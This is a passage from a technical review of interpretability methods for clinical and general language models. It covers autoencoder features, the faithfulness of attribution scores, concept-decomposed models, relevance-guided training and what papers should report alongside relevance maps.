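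*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applied autoencoders to ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which used MIMIC-IV discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Patients died within that period after about 3.7% of the 49,832 admissions. The autoencoders had at least 8,192 features, with 64 active per token in the main version. A language model classified each feature three times, using ten passages, as related to mortality or as an artefact of formatting or de-identification. If all three classifications were "artefact", Mu and Chen subtracted the feature from the vectors and trained the upper layers without it.

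They scored each remaining feature by a version of gradient times input, with s as the logit and t as the position:

Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ · (∇ₜs · dⱼ)

The baseline here is the feature switched off. On 30 notes, they also switched off about 180 features one at a time and measured the real change in the logit. The scores ranked the features almost exactly as the measured changes did (a Spearman correlation of 0.976), but their average relative error was 0.38. Token scores are also more accurate about order than amounts, but in most tests their order was far less accurate than it was here.

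The meaning of the features is less certain. Independent walking lowered predicted mortality and palliative care raised it, as a doctor would expect. But the feature that raised it most was a "soft" abdomen, which is a normal finding. Another feature is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but its sample passage lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which looks more like advice on when to call the doctor. The language model also labelled between 71 and 80% of all features as related to mortality, so this label does not distinguish much. Mu and Chen acknowledge that no clinician checked the labels.

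The labels do carry some information, since blocking artefact features improved ClinicalBERT's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality features made them worse. In one set-up, suppressing artefacts raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting visible artefacts from the text before training gave 0.855 without an autoencoder. Across eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, the area under the ROC curve improved significantly in four, and the area under the precision–recall curve in none. All runs used one random seed and data from one hospital.

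### When feature scores fail

Xie and Al-Moubayed obtained much weaker results. They used GPT-2 and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, on which they trained small classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive. They then compared the classifiers' SHAP scores with the effect of increasing each of 116 features inside GPT-2. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero.

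The GPT-2 result probably differs from Mu and Chen's 0.976 because Mu and Chen scored features for the same logit that they then measured. In the GPT-2 experiment, SHAP explained the small classifier, while the intervention changed GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful". A feature can help a separate classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 does not use it that way. Clinical researchers risk the same mismatch if they train a simple model on a network's vectors and present the simple model's explanation as an explanation of the network.

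SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other fairly well for the neural network (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), although none tracked the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods in a clinical paper is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Averaging scores over many sentences also made them worse. Among features active in a given sentence, scores for that sentence correlated weakly but positively with the direction of the effect (0.14 and 0.09), while the averaged scores correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44). A ranked list for a whole cohort of patients could lose the direction in the same way.

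Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to make explanations more stable. Their ModernBERT model used text generated from research records to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from controls, with 72% accuracy. They applied six attribution methods and trained another network to merge the results into one set of scores. For the Alzheimer's group, adding an autoencoder lowered this network's instability under small input changes from 5.05 to 1.62. The instability of gradient times activation hardly changed, going from 5.61 to 5.63.

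The improvement is hard to interpret because the merging network was trained partly to improve the same stability measures, and a map that never changes is perfectly stable without explaining any prediction. Mamalakis and colleagues report no test of whether removing the highlighted text changes the prediction, yet they suggest using the scores to decide which cognitive tests patients need. Deciding that would require leaving out a test's results and measuring how much accuracy falls.

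Autoencoders also have a stability problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work in which different random seeds produced different features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some measures.

### Training a model to be explainable

The same paper argues for building explanations into models during training and presents Steerling-8B, a general language model. Just before the output layer, the model splits each vector into a part made of about 33,000 named concepts, a part made of unnamed concepts, and a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. For example, a logit of 2.0 might be the sum of 1.4 from named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed ones and 0.1 from the remainder.

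This exactness applies only to the last step. A concept's activation still depends on the whole text through all the layers below, so the sum does not show which words activated it. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender.

For words, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The model was trained to fill in masked text, so inputs with masked words resemble its training data, which answers the main objection to removal tests. But integrated gradients also use blends of the mask and the word, which were not part of training. A familiar baseline also doesn't make integrated gradients predict the effect of removing a word, and they fail to do so even in the toy classifier. The paper judges scores by whether they predict interventions, but its four interpretability metrics all concern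 the concepts, and none compares word scores with removals. A hospital that wants only valid removal tests could more cheaply fine-tune its classifier on randomly masked notes.

Training can also shift relevance towards the text that experts consider important. In *DecSelfMask*, Ferrazzi, Merler and colleagues (2026) used 1.9 million notes from an Italian emergency department and 136 classification tasks. For a task such as "asthma", they used AttnLRP, rather than human annotations, to find the stretches of an unlabelled note that were most relevant when the model generated that word. If a note had at least two such stretches, they masked one and trained the model to reconstruct it.

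The training raised the macro-F1 of Qwen3-8B with a classification layer from 52.5 to 60.3. Masking random passages instead gave 56.4, so choosing passages by relevance accounts for about half of the gain. AttnLRP relevance on text that annotators had marked also rose, by 37.2%. In one example about pacemakers, relevance moved from words about breathlessness to "PM", the abbreviation for the device.

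The 37.2% does not show whether the classifier now depends more on the marked text. It comes from the same attribution method that selected the training passages, and it refers to generating the name of the task, not to choosing the label. Training on marked evidence improved the attention scores of Edin and colleagues' coding model but hardly improved its gradient scores, so better-looking scores need not mean that a model uses different words. Deleting the marked passages and comparing how far the output for the correct label falls before and after training would show whether the classifier depends on them more. Ferrazzi and colleagues report no such test, and they warn against treating relevance as a faithful causal explanation.

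### What to report beside a relevance map

Most clinical papers will continue to print relevance maps, which take far less work than controlled edits. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, arguing that a heat map is meaningful only alongside the assumptions behind it. For a clinical classifier, a short table could list the essentials. The entries here are invented.

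| Item | Example of a sufficient statement |
|---|---|
| Output explained | The logit for ICD-10 code J18.9 (pneumonia), not the probability |
| Method | Integrated gradients with 100 steps; scores add up to within 5% of the difference in logits |
| Baseline | Mask tokens between the start and end markers; logit −4.1 |
| Seeds | Five trained copies; two copies shared 55% of their highlighted words on average |
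| Merging | Signed scores added over embedding numbers and word pieces |
| Filtering | Punctuation hidden in the figure; full list in the appendix |
| Removal test | Masking the top ten words lowered the logit by 2.3 on average in 200 notes; ten random words, by 0.2 |

A list that combines scores from many notes needs two averages for each word, one of its signed scores and one of their absolute values. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde calculate both. If "pneumonia" scores +0.8 in one note and −0.8 in another, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.8. Together, the averages show that the word matters but its direction varies between notes. Fan and colleagues' list of words about kidney tumours gave only absolute values.

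A paper should state exactly how its removal test removes words, because the method can change the result. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. On Hindi text, replacement raised GPT-2's faithfulness score from 65.4% to 68.8% but lowered Llama 3.1's to 35.1%, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful". Reporting scores for both methods is more convincing than reporting only one.

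Two tests can also measure the same thing. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde define a deletion test, which masks the highlighted words, and an insertion test, which starts with those words masked and restores them. If nothing else is masked, restoring them recovers the original text, so both tests give the same number. The insertion test adds information only if it starts from a note that lacks other words too, such as a fully masked one. Either test also has to be run on random words for comparison. If masking the ten highest-scoring words changes the output no more than masking ten random ones, the map should not be presented as an explanation of the prediction.
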